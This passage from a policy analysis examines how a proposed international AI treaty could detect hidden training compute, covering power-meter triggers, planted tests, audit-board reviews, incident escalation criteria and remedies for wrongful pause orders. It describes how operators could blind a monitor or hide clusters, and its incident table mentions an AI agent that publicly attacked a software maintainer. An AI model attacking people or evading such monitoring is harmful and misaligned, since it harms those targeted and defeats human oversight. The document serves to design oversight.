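Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimated how many American buildings would look suspicious in electricity data. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, draw about 26 kilowatts with their cooling, roughly as much as 20 homes. About 943,000 commercial buildings, 16 per cent of the country's total, use more than 25 kilowatts on average, so a trigger based on average use alone would flag all of them.

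AI chips that train day and night use electricity much more steadily than an office that closes in the evening, so a trigger could also require a nearly constant load. The number of innocent buildings that would still meet it is uncertain. A national computer model contains 492,000 buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, and only about eight of them have such a steady load. In a sample of real meters, 6 out of 796 did. If that share held nationally, there would be about 3,700. The meters are a convenience sample, so the true number may be much lower, but a body that relied only on the model could be unprepared for the number of innocent buildings it would have to visit.

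Some hidden clusters would not stand out in the data, and only physical inspections could find them. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need roughly as many inspections as its workplace safety agency carries out, about 30,000 a year. That is a lot for a new international body but well within what a large government already does.

Electricity companies have some experience with such searches. Sacramento's public utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the 16 chips would use. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from different points in its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing power, and eventually cut annual theft by more than 80 per cent. This drop is good evidence that the method finds real offenders, but it does not show how many innocent customers came under suspicion,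 which an audit board would also want to know.

### A quiet trigger may be a blind one

A trigger that rarely accuses the innocent may be excellent, or it may have stopped working. Kimpson showed how easily this can happen.

Kimpson's monitor uses two sets of recordings of declared work, which together form the reference. It learns from the first set what normal work looks like, then scores every later stretch of current for how unusual it is. The second set fixes the threshold, just high enough that the monitor would flag only 5 per cent of that set. Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training in declared work and changed what the reference contained.

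| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Learning set complete; threshold set covers text generation and idle time | Detected all 188 episodes | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Both sets contain only text generation | 164 episodes began when an alarm was already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Learning set contains only text generation; threshold set also contains idle time | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms |

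When both sets left out idle time, the monitor's alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because inspectors would soon realise that something was wrong. When only the learning set left out idle time, the failure was silent. The monitor scored idle time as very unusual, which raised the threshold so far that hidden training also fell below it. This monitor raised slightly fewer false alarms than the working one, so it would seem better if judged on false alarms alone.

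The body can expose this with a planted test, which laboratory papers call a positive control. It runs a known violation, or a harmless stand-in for one, to see whether the trigger fires. Kimpson gave both monitors recordings of training that nobody had tried to hide. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the blind one flagged 0.17 per cent.

But an easy planted test can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. In another experiment, Kimpson added 18 short stretches of ordinary training to the 340 stretches that set the threshold. The monitor then missed the best-hidden training run completely, though it still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training. A planted test therefore has to be about as hard to detect as the violations the body fears, and even then it can't show that the monitor would catch a disguise nobody has thought of.

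The experiment also shows how an operator could sabotage the monitor by secretly training a model while inspectors record the reference. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and make sure no training is under way. Without that check, a planted test with undisguised training might never reveal the sabotage.

The audit board should choose the planted tests, because the enforcement body could choose easy ones for itself. The operator would have to know about a test on its own chips, but the officials who handle the alarms should not. Before each test, the board could put a sealed entry in the public log, committing to the time, place and expected result. The body could not then deny that a failed test had happened, and nobody could later mistake the test for a real violation.

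Without planted tests, public pressure could make a trigger worse. After an embarrassing false alarm like the one in the invented case, officials might raise the threshold. Complaints would fall and the published false-positive rate would improve, but the public figures would not show whether the trigger had also stopped detecting violations. The body should therefore always publish false-positive rates together with the results of planted tests.

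### Counting violations that nobody found

Planted tests measure how well a trigger detects violations that the board can imagine. Its sensitivity to real violations is harder to measure because nobody has a list of them.

Sensitivity is the share of all violations on which the triggers fired. In the invented year described earlier, the triggers fired 400 times and officials confirmed two violations. The log would look the same whether the triggers missed no violations (a sensitivity of 100 per cent), two (50 per cent) or 18 (10 per cent).

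Investigating only the sites where a trigger has fired makes the problem worse, because officials never learn how many of the other sites had violations. Medical researchers have a similar difficulty when doctors order a definitive test only for patients whose first test was positive. Even the predictive value is uncertain in the invented year, because officials investigated only 60 of the 400 alarms and some of the other 340 might have been real.

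The obvious remedy is to inspect some sites at random, including those where no trigger has fired and nobody suspects a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest more random sampling and focused investigation as one response to ambiguous findings, because anomalies often have legitimate explanations. Random inspections also help the audit board, since only their targets are chosen independently of the triggers and officials' suspicions. If violations are rare, however, the body would need many random inspections to learn much.

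Violations discovered in other ways can also help estimate how many the triggers miss. Suppose that over several years the triggers find 12 violations and whistleblowers report five, three of which the triggers also found. The triggers therefore found 60 per cent of the violations that whistleblowers reported. If they also found 60 per cent of all violations, there were about 20 in total, and both methods missed about six. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. The method works only if the two lists are independent. A small project run by loyal staff who know how to avoid the meters would probably be on neither list, so the true number of missed violations could be higher.

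### Triggers that depend on someone reporting

Some triggers start with a report instead of a meter reading. For example, a company might have to report the theft of a model, and an official would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. These rules have error rates too, but few people have tried to test them.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, whether the harm crossed borders and whether the incident was a near miss. Some dangers, such as AI help with biological or chemical weapons, lead to immediate escalation even if nobody has been harmed yet. The researchers then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents.

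| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: needs international coordination | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with an AI coding tool; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert: share information or offer support | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
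| Discard: no international response | An alleged plot to use ricin; military targeting with AI; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

These results cannot be used to estimate sensitivity, because there were only ten cases, the researchers picked them to cover different risks, and no independent judge had decided the right answers beforehand. The ricin plot was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, although this is often unknown early in an investigation. The criteria also did not cover the school shooting, because AI was a possible source of warning and not a cause of the attack.

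Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that cause existing rules to miss incidents. The most dangerous one for an enforcement body is waiting for confirmed harm. Under California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may see the theft but is unlikely to see what the thief does next. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by letting the agency order a pause over worrisome capabilities or behaviour before anyone is hurt.

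The same words in MIRI's draft also create a legal test that nobody can apply in practice, because the draft does not say how to measure "worrisome". Gomez and colleagues point to the same problem in the EU AI Act, which counts certain breaches of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents without specifying what a developer should look for in its data. Precise limits can also miss incidents that do considerable harm. SB 53 sets some of its limits at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

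Rules can also miss harm when they apply to each incident separately. At the peak of the deepfake incident, users of the chatbot Grok were producing about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour. A single image might rate as only moderately serious, but together they were severe. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures that share a cause. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for training runs, since a trigger that compares each run with a limit of 10²² FLOP would miss 20 related runs just below it.

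The remaining pattern is to look for distinct events when the harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger based on incidents would either always be on or never fire, depending on whether that number counts as an incident. Gomez and colleagues recommend measuring a normal level and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally, much as banks monitor their losses from fraud. This method would need agreed definitions and regular data from several companies, neither of which exists yet. It could also make a harmful level look acceptable because it was stable.

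All these rules depend on someone reporting incidents. Gomez and colleagues observe that AI developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it. They conclude that reporting should be mandatory, but even then the audit board would not know how many incidents a company had kept to itself. The board could roughly estimate this by having inspectors search a random sample of the company's internal records for incidents that met the criteria and check how many the company had reported.

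## Running the quarterly review and changing a threshold

An error rate is only useful if somebody measures it the same way every time and can act on the result. If the enforcement body did this alone, its officials could pick a convenient cut-off date, classify awkward cases in their own favour or withhold a bad report. The audit board should therefore run the review, following a procedure set by the treaty.

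### The eight steps

The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies already requires states to update their registers of AI chips at least every 90 days, so a quarterly review would fit its schedule. The review could start the day after each quarter ends and finish within 45 days. The roles and deadlines below are suggestions.

| Step | Who does it | What the body must not control |
|---|---|---|
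| 1. Freeze the data (day 1) | The outside custodian copies the meter data, log and case files | The cut-off date or the copy |
| 2. Reconcile the log with the source files (by day 10) | The board's staff | Which entries the staff compare |
| 3. Label each alarm true, false or unresolved (by day 25) | Two reviewers from the board, working separately | The final label |
| 4. Inspect a random sample of sites where no trigger fired (by day 30) | The body's inspectors, with board staff present | The draw |
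| 5. Run planted tests (throughout the quarter) | Specialists whom the board hires | The number, timing or difficulty of the tests |
| 6. Calculate the rates (by day 35) | The board's statistician | The formulas |
| 7. Decide on changes (by day 42) | The body proposes and the board assesses | The estimate of what a change would do |
| 8. Publish (day 45) | The board | The date, or the text beyond objections on listed grounds for secrecy |

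Freezing the data at the cut-off prevents officials from spending the first week of the review tidying up embarrassing cases. The custodian puts a hash of the copied data in the public log, so nobody can swap the copy later unnoticed. Evidence that arrives after the cut-off goes into the next report as a correction, and the original figure stays visible beside it.

Staff have to check that every log entry has a case file and that every alarm in the raw meter data has a log entry. Staff should also look for gaps in the meter data, since a disconnected meter raises no alarms.

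For the third step, reviewers need strict definitions. An alarm is true only if evidence other than the trigger, such as hidden chips found by inspectors, confirms a violation. It is false only if someone has identified an innocent cause. Any other alarm is unresolved. In the invented case of the mistaken pause order, the alarm would have been unresolved on day 11 and false from day 32, when the engineer found the faulty valve.

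The board probably can't afford its own inspectorate, so the body's inspectors would have to visit the randomly chosen sites. They should not know whether a site was chosen at random or because of a suspicion, because people search less carefully when they expect to find nothing.

In the seventh step, the body may propose a new threshold, but it must wait for the board to publish the likely effect on both kinds of error. If the board objects, the Executive Council must vote and give its reasons. Except in an emergency, a change takes effect at the start of the next quarter and applies to every state.

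### Alarms that nobody can explain

Suppose the triggers raise 20 alarms in a quarter. Reviewers confirm one violation, find innocent causes for 13 alarms and cannot settle the other six. If the board counts the six as false, the predictive value is 5 per cent. If it drops them, the figure is 7 per cent (one in 14). If all six were violations, it would be 35 per cent. An honest board would report the full range of 5 to 35 per cent.

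The board should carry each unresolved alarm forward from quarter to quarter. Counting these alarms as false would hide any violations among them and could make the trigger look worse than it is, which would give officials an excuse to raise the threshold. Leaving them out of the statistics would let an operator remove an alarm from the count by destroying the records that inspectors asked for. The board should also publish the number of unresolved alarms in each group of states. If half of one group's alarms stay unresolved and only a tenth of another's do, someone in the first group may be hiding something, or inspectors may be giving up too easily there.

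### What one quarter can reveal

If a trigger catches all 20 planted violations in a test, the board can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses no more than about 14 per cent of violations like the ones in the test. A trigger that misses a share *m* of such violations has a (1 − *m*)²⁰ chance of catching all 20, which is still about 5 per cent when *m* is 14 per cent.

To get that limit below 5 per cent, the board needs 59 tests without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the trigger misses one, the board needs 93 tests. Dividing the tests between types of violation raises the limit for each type. If 20 tests are spread evenly over four disguises, each disguise gets five, and the limit for each is 45 per cent even if the trigger misses none.

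The random inspections are even weaker proof that nobody is cheating. Suppose no trigger fired at 180 sites, and inspectors visit 20 of them and find nothing. Even if the inspectors never miss a violation, that result is consistent, at the same confidence level, with violations at up to 23 of the 180 sites.

Random inspections may deter violators even when a clean result is weak evidence of compliance. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, considers how to search thousands of satellites for hidden nuclear warheads. If inspectors check a random tenth of the satellites and recognise a warhead nine times out of ten, they have a 37 per cent chance of catching a state that has hidden five warheads. Huber suggests that this may be enough to deter it. The same arithmetic applies to five secret training projects among 200 data centres, provided each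 is at a different site.

The number of false alarms also varies by chance. In the earlier example of 200 data centres, the expected number was 18 a quarter. If the alarms are independent, chance alone will produce 26 or more in about one of every 20 quarters, and 10 or fewer in about one of every 33. A rise from 18 to 25 is therefore no reason to change anything. But if the true rate had gone up by half, to 27 a quarter, the board would have only about a 60 per cent chance of seeing 26 or more in the next report.

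### Putting quarters together

Pooling results across quarters helps with both problems. If four quarters of 20 tests each pass without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate falls to 3.7 per cent. One quarter with 26 false alarms could easily be bad luck, but four such quarters would total 104 where the board expected 72, and the chance of a total that high by luck alone is less than one in 4,000.

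The board can only pool results from the same version of a trigger, so every change of threshold partly resets the count, which is a good reason to avoid frequent small adjustments. Pooling can also hide a sudden failure. If a trigger passes all 20 of its tests in each of three quarters and then misses 10 out of 20 in the fourth, the pooled miss rate is 12.5 per cent, though the rate for the latest quarter is 50 per cent.

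A running chart avoids this by showing each quarter separately, with lines that mark unusual results. The board might ask for an explanation at 26 false alarms and open an inquiry at 31, a level that would occur by chance about once in 300 quarters. A line at 10 would flag a trigger with suspiciously few false alarms. If the board watched 20 such triggers, about one would reach 26 by chance in a typical quarter, so the board should respond to that result by asking for an explanation, not by changing the threshold.

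### Choosing a threshold from the costs of error

To set a threshold, somebody has to decide how much worse one type of error is than the other, even if the error rates have been measured perfectly.

For example, the power meter described earlier had a sensitivity of 90, 70 or 40 per cent, depending on the threshold. Suppose one month in 1,000 contains a violation.

| Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 months | Expected misses | Best choice if a miss costs |
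|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 megawatts | 60 | 0.1 | More than 225 times a false alarm |
| 0.9 megawatts | 15 | 0.3 | 37 to 225 times |
| 1.0 megawatts | 4 | 0.6 | Less than 37 times |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.9 megawatts, for example, adds 11 false alarms and prevents 0.3 misses, so it is worthwhile if one miss does more harm than 11 ÷ 0.3, or about 37, false alarms. If violations were ten times as common, all these ratios would be a tenth as large.

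The harm from a false alarm depends on what officials do next. The threshold should be high if every alarm stops a training run, but it can be low if an alarm only leads to a request for records.

The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to act on an alarm at once. In the example of 200 sites, there were about 21 false alarms for each real one, so pausing a run immediately is justified only if letting a violation continue would do more than about 21 times as much harm as a wrongful pause.

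Checking before pausing is usually much better than pausing immediately. The second check described earlier, which compares workload records with power use, recognised 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of compliant sites. Pausing after every alarm would mean 18 wrongful pauses a quarter. Checking first would reduce that to 0.9, but would miss an average of 0.09 violations. If each check costs 2 per cent as much as a wrongful pause, the quarter's checks would together cost about as much as 0.4 of a wrongful pause. Pausing immediately would then be better only if a missed violation cost more than about 190 times as much as a wrongful pause.

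A body that stopped about 21 honest operators for each guilty one would probably lose the support of the states it depends on. People who share MIRI's fears might still accept that ratio, since they think one superintelligence could kill everyone, but few violations would be anywhere near that point. Their argument is stronger when the check is slow. If a run could finish in three days and the check takes four, a body that checks first could be too late to stop it. The body should therefore have a deadline for the check, perhaps 24 hours at the largest sites.

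### Twenty inspections a year

The number of alarms also has to fit the number of inspections allowed. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, though a majority of the Executive Council can change that limit. The 200 sites would set off about 75 alarms a year. If half the sites were in the United States and each alarm there led to a challenge inspection, the body would use up its 20 American inspections in July. Checking records first would leave only three or four American cases a year.

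The cap matters most for undeclared sites, because declared data centres are already under continuous verification. One estimate in the previous section was that about 3,700 innocent American buildings have a suspiciously steady power load. At 20 inspections a year, checking them all would take 185 years. National authorities would have to do most of these inspections, and the body's inspectors would repeat a random sample of them.

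Random inspections should have their own allowance. If they counted against the same 20, officials would have to give up a visit to a suspect each time they wanted to measure how much the triggers miss, and they would nearly always visit the suspect instead.

### Three inspections or seven

States have argued over such numbers before. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

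Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. Politicians could also use real technical doubts for their own purposes. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do undetected.

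This has happened in other years besides 1963. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with striking exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, and the 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons scored 59. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does.

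An audit board can show governments the trade-offs in setting a threshold, though the choice remains political. It could tell the Council that a threshold of 0.8 megawatts produces 45 more false alarms per 1,000 months than 0.9, and 0.2 fewer misses, and ask governments which they prefer. Daley recommends something similar for tests of evasion, with scenarios both sides have agreed beforehand, independent replication and published confidence intervals. A government could still reject a sensible threshold, but it would find it harder to pretend that the engineers had made the decision.

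### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency decides in advance how much missing material it wants to detect, how soon and with what probability. The amounts, called significant quantities, include 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The agency estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

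Inspectors commonly choose a low, medium or high probability of detection (20, 50 or 90 per cent) and use it to calculate how many items to check. The real chance of detection can be lower, because an instrument may fail to recognise a faulty item in the sample. If only one item is faulty, a 90 per cent chance of picking it and a 90 per cent chance of recognising it give an 81 per cent chance of detecting it. If the sample contains a faulty item, inspectors can draw a second sample.

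The agency also sets the probability of a false alarm before it runs its statistical tests, usually at a small value such as 1 per cent. An AI enforcement body should also set the probability in advance, but not at 1 per cent. A test with that false-alarm rate, run once a year at 200 plants, would produce about two false alarms a year. If it were run every day at 200 data centres, it would produce about 180 a quarter.

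These goals give reviewers something to compare results with. An AI treaty could require, for instance, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP before it finishes. MIRI's draft contains no such target, and without one, reviewers could not tell whether a miss rate of 14 per cent was a failure.

### Reviews of American surveillance

The US government has long run regular compliance reviews of secret work. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The section expired on 12 June 2026, but existing orders remain in force (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before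 New Congress* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA) selects the targets, and its rules require a joint team from the Department of Justice and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to review compliance every 60 days. The reviewers work outside the NSA but are part of the same government. Every six months, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send an assessment to the surveillance court and Congress.

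ODNI's *29th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025) uses one main measure for the NSA, the number of targeting mistakes as a percentage of the phone numbers and accounts under surveillance. It shows rates between 0.10 and 1.00 per cent over ten periods. The rate rose in the latest period, mostly because one office had misunderstood part of the rules. Without those mistakes, mistakes of the same type would have fallen by 57.4 per cent. A similar misunderstanding at one office had caused most of an earlier jump.

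An audit board would face the same problem, because one bad software update could set off alarms at 30 sites. The limits of 26 and 31 on the running chart assume independent alarms, so the board should count causes as well as alarms.

The public version of the American assessment gives many of the rates but blacks out the numbers behind them, so outsiders can't work out whether a change is larger than chance would produce. It also came out very late. The assessment covers June to November 2022 and is dated September 2024, but it was not released until 11 July 2025 (ODNI, 2025), more than two and a half years after the period ended. Congress had changed the law in the meantime.

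A falling number of incidents can also mean that reviewers looked less often. The board should therefore print the number of checks next to every error rate.

### Undercover tests at airports

Planted tests have a long history at American airports. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) reports that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security carried out eight undercover audits of passenger and baggage screening between 2004 and 2016. The inspector general's office is separate from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the screeners and also tests them itself.

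CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reports that in 2015 the inspector general's testers got banned items past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Seventy tests were enough to show that screening was failing badly, because the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate runs from about 88 to 99 per cent. A small sample can reveal a very bad trigger, but confirming that a trigger is excellent takes a larger one.

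The result was not a fair estimate of an ordinary smuggler's chances. Good Morning America reported that a former head of the TSA had called such testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. An audit board also needs hard tests, but it should publish their results separately from easy-test results so that nobody confuses the two.

The secretary of homeland security ordered immediate corrective action, according to the Washington Examiner's *TSA missed 95 percent of weapons, explosives in security tests*. Lasting repairs took much longer. At a 2019 U.S. House hearing, the chair said that undercover tests had identified nine vulnerabilities since 2015 and that the TSA had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. The TSA sometimes took up to seven months just to assign an official to a problem, The Hill reported.

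These findings came from Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), who observed 26 tests. *Aviation Security*, the GAO's report, found that the TSA had become better at running tests but that its process for fixing the weaknesses had not fully worked. After the auditors recommended deadlines, the department added them and provided for a named "vulnerability owner" to lead each repair, according to a later GAO statement. The GAO had already recommended in 2008 that the TSA record why screeners failed.

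An audit board's report should give the cause of each missed test, the person responsible for fixing it and the deadline. An official's assurance that a meter now works is not much more reliable than the earlier assurance that it worked, so the board should then repeat the test.

### How a review can go wrong

Staff tend to improve whatever number their superiors judge them by. Engineers might adjust a detector until it recognised the board's planted tests, perhaps because the tests always used the same AI model, without making it better at finding real violations. Officials might merge several false alarms at one site into a single "event". The board can reduce the first problem by changing the tests and withholding some, so that engineers learn only the overall result. To address the second, it should count alarms from the raw meter data.

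Predictable tests are nearly as bad as easy ones. If the board always ran 20 tests a quarter, officials could relax after the twentieth. The board should choose both the number of tests and their dates at random, while keeping the yearly total high enough for reliable statistics. Nuclear inspectors similarly carry out some inspections on random dates and others without notice.

Political pressure would usually be for looser thresholds, because only false alarms produce complaints. Suppose a powerful state persuades the body to raise the range of its power meters from 0.8–0.95 megawatts to 0.9–1.05. Under the eight steps, the board would first have to publish how many more violations the meters would probably miss. The log should also contain the state's request, so readers can see who asked for the change. Political pressure would still have some effect, because officials can anticipate a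 complaint and propose the change themselves.

### When a quarter is too slow

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, working at 40 per cent of their peak speed, reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. If its meter broke on the first day of a quarter, the operator could complete 30 illegal runs before the review started.

Automatic checks can find the crudest failures much sooner. The body could feed every monitor a recording of undisguised training once a day and send an alert if the monitor failed to flag it. It could also watch for bursts of alarms. At 18 false alarms a quarter, the body would expect one every five days, and four would fall on the same day by chance only about once in 48 years. Four in a day would suggest a shared cause, such as a heatwave, a bad software update or several operators cheating together.

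MIRI's draft lets the Director-General change some legal limits immediately, but that power does not cover the methods of verification. A new setting for a faulty detector would apparently go to the Executive Council, which tries to reach consensus for 24 hours and then votes. This is fast for an international organisation, but it leaves a technical repair to 15 governments. A treaty could instead let the body's technical staff make emergency changes under rules like these:

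1. Only a listed event allows an emergency change, such as a missed daily check, a burst of alarms, signs of tampering or a newly discovered way round the detector.
2. Two officials from different divisions sign the change, and the log records it before it takes effect. They may seal the new setting but not the existence of the change or the reason for it.
3. A stricter setting can start inquiries but cannot by itself justify a pause order.
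4. Officials may loosen a setting or switch off a trigger only if another check covers the affected sites in the meantime.
5. The old version keeps running on the same data, and the body records its alarms without acting on them, so that the board can compare the two.
6. The change lapses after 30 days unless the board has tested it and the Council has approved it. Officials cannot reissue it on the same grounds.

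The fourth rule would matter most after an embarrassing mistake. In the invented case, once the engineer found the faulty valve, officials might want to raise the threshold in every hall with the same cooling system. They could do so immediately if they also put separate meters on the cooling units. If those meters worked, the board could make them permanent at the next review and restore the old threshold. The body would then have fewer false alarms without missing more violations.

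## Correcting wrongful actions and facing a state that refuses

The quarterly review can fix a meter that mistakes cooling units for hidden chips, but it does not help an operator whose chips have already been shut down. The treaty must also specify what happens when the audit board finds that a particular enforcement action was wrong. Powerful states may ignore that finding, as they have often ignored those of arms inspectors.

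### What should follow an adverse finding

An adverse finding is the board's published conclusion that an action broke the treaty or that the evidence did not justify it. Such a finding could create five duties. The deadlines for these duties are suggestions.

1. **Reply.** The body answers within 72 hours if the measure is still in force, and within 14 days if it has ended.
2. **Fresh decision.** An official who took no part in the case decides again and considers milder measures.
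3. **Correction.** The body adds a correcting entry to the log and sends it to everyone who received the original.
4. **Compensation.** The operator recovers the direct cost of the mistake.
5. **Reasons for refusal.** If the body rejects the finding, the Director-General signs a public answer to each point in it.

The body has to send out corrections because a bank or customer that read about a pause order may never check the log again. The treaty should define what counts as an adequate answer to a finding, or the Director-General could just "note" it. If no adequate answer arrives by the deadline, the order should lapse if it is still in force.

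The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has no compensation clause. In the invented case, the pause order kept 512 chips idle for 21 days, or about 258,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that time is worth about $516,000.

Having to pay compensation would give officials a reason to check workload records before ordering a pause. In the earlier example of 200 data centres, there were 18 false alarms a quarter. If each led to a pause like this one, compensation would cost about $37 million a year. Checking the records first would cut that to under $2 million. But a body that had to pay might also hesitate to stop a dangerous run at a site with 10,000 chips, where three idle weeks would cost about $10 million. As a compromise, the body's own budget could cover the first $100,000 of each claim, and a fund financed by member states could cover the rest.

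### Advice, suspension or command

If the board's power is advisory, the body must respond to a finding but can keep its order in force. If the power is suspensive, the order lapses after a fixed time unless someone in authority renews it. If the power is binding, the finding itself ends the order.

Suppose the operator in the invented case complains to the board on day 12, the day after the pause order, and a panel drawn by lot reports on day 15. The panel sees from the log that inspectors had not ruled out innocent causes. It also notices that the order made little sense even if the suspicion was right, because it stopped the 512 declared chips, which had passed inspection, and would have left any hidden chips running.

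| Board's power | What happens after day 15 | Days stopped | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The body rejects the finding and lifts the order only on day 32 | 21 | $516,000 |
| Suspensive, with 72 hours to renew | Nobody renews the order, so it lapses on day 18 | 7 | $172,000 |
| Binding | The order ends at once | 4 | $98,000 |

Suspensive power seems a better default than binding power. If the body still believes the order is justified, it can keep it, but someone has to sign it again publicly after reading the criticism. Binding power looks best here because the panel was right, but it would also let two mistaken members of a three-person panel restart an illegal run, which the largest sites could finish within days.

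A finding that an order has no log entry or the wrong signature could be binding, because nobody has to weigh any risks to make it. At the largest sites, however, a disputed order should stay in force while the Executive Council votes on it, with a limit of 24 hours.

### How the pause order ends

With suspensive power, the invented case ends two weeks earlier. On day 16 an official from another division takes over the file and orders a separate meter for the back-up cooling units. By the next morning it has accounted for the missing quarter of a megawatt. Nobody renews the order, the chips restart on day 18, and the run finishes around day 24, a week late. The log then gains a correction:

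> Case 0147, entry 6, corrects entry 4. The evidence did not justify the pause order, and the order could not have stopped the hardware that inspectors suspected. There was no violation. Compensation is due for five days.

The panel awards compensation for five of the seven days, about $123,000, because a proper check would have taken two days anyway. The body objects that the operator's own valve caused the alarm, but the panel replies that this justified an inspection, not the order.

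At the quarterly review, the body's engineers propose a new version of the meter that ignores power used for cooling. Before agreeing, the board asks them whether an operator could wire hidden chips to the cooling circuit.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Money can make up for most of the harm from a wrongful pause. It can't undo an inspector's leak of training code to a rival, or restore a model that an operator was ordered to delete if no copy exists. Destroyed chips can be replaced, but an air strike could also kill people and start a war.

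Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council reviews a strike only after it has begun. If the Council finds the strike was unnecessary, it can penalise the attacking state as it would any other violator. A penalty might deter further unjustified strikes, but it does nothing for the victims.

Some of the review therefore has to happen before a strike. A state planning one could show its evidence to three members of the audit board, who would have 24 hours to write an opinion. The opinion would go into the log as a sealed entry and become public after the strike. The members could not veto the strike, but leaders who went ahead on weak evidence would know that a written warning would soon be public. In a real emergency, the members could write their opinion afterwards, using a copy of the evidence made before the strike.

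### The Kadi cases

The best precedent for challenging secret international enforcement comes from the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism sanctions list. A committee of the Council's 15 members decides who goes on the list, and every state must then freeze those people's assets and stop them from travelling. On 17 October 2001 the committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence, and only a government could ask the committee to remove him.

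Kadi sued in the EU's courts. A lower court largely declined to review the Security Council's decision, but in September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze as it applied to him, because he had no chance to defend himself. It gave the EU three months to correct this. The European Commission sent him a summary of the committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen. The General Court annulled that measure in 2010, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the result. It held that the EU had to substantiate at least one allegation and had produced no evidence to do so.

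The judges had no authority over the UN list, but they could stop the EU from enforcing it. This gave the Security Council a practical reason to improve its procedure. In December 2009, 15 months after the first Court of Justice judgment, the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Governments would not go further, and Lang (2021) writes in *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* that a court was "never in the cards". The European judgments raised a reasonable worry that if courts in each region could set sanctions aside, terrorists' financiers could move their money to wherever judges were most sympathetic.

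### How the Ombudsperson works

At first the Ombudsperson could only make observations, and a single committee member could keep a name on the list. The Council changed this in June 2011. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. In the office's first decade, the committee never overturned a recommendation. The rule is close to the suspensive power described above, because a listing ends unless governments act to keep it.

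The UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) gives the dates of Yassine Chekkouri's successful case.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2023 | The office sends the petition to the committee and starts gathering information from states |
| 23 December 2023 | Information-gathering ends and a period of dialogue with the petitioner begins |
| 23 April 2024 | The Ombudsperson submits a full report |
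| 21 June 2024 | The Ombudsperson presents it to the committee |
| 23 August 2024 | The committee removes Chekkouri from the list |
| 6 September 2024 | Chekkouri receives formal notice and a redacted copy of the report |

The Ombudsperson can usually question petitioners in person and has 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information. The Ombudsperson assesses whether the listing has a reasonable and credible basis today. Since June 2024, petitioners have received a nearly complete copy of the Ombudsperson's report instead of a summary, whether they win or lose.

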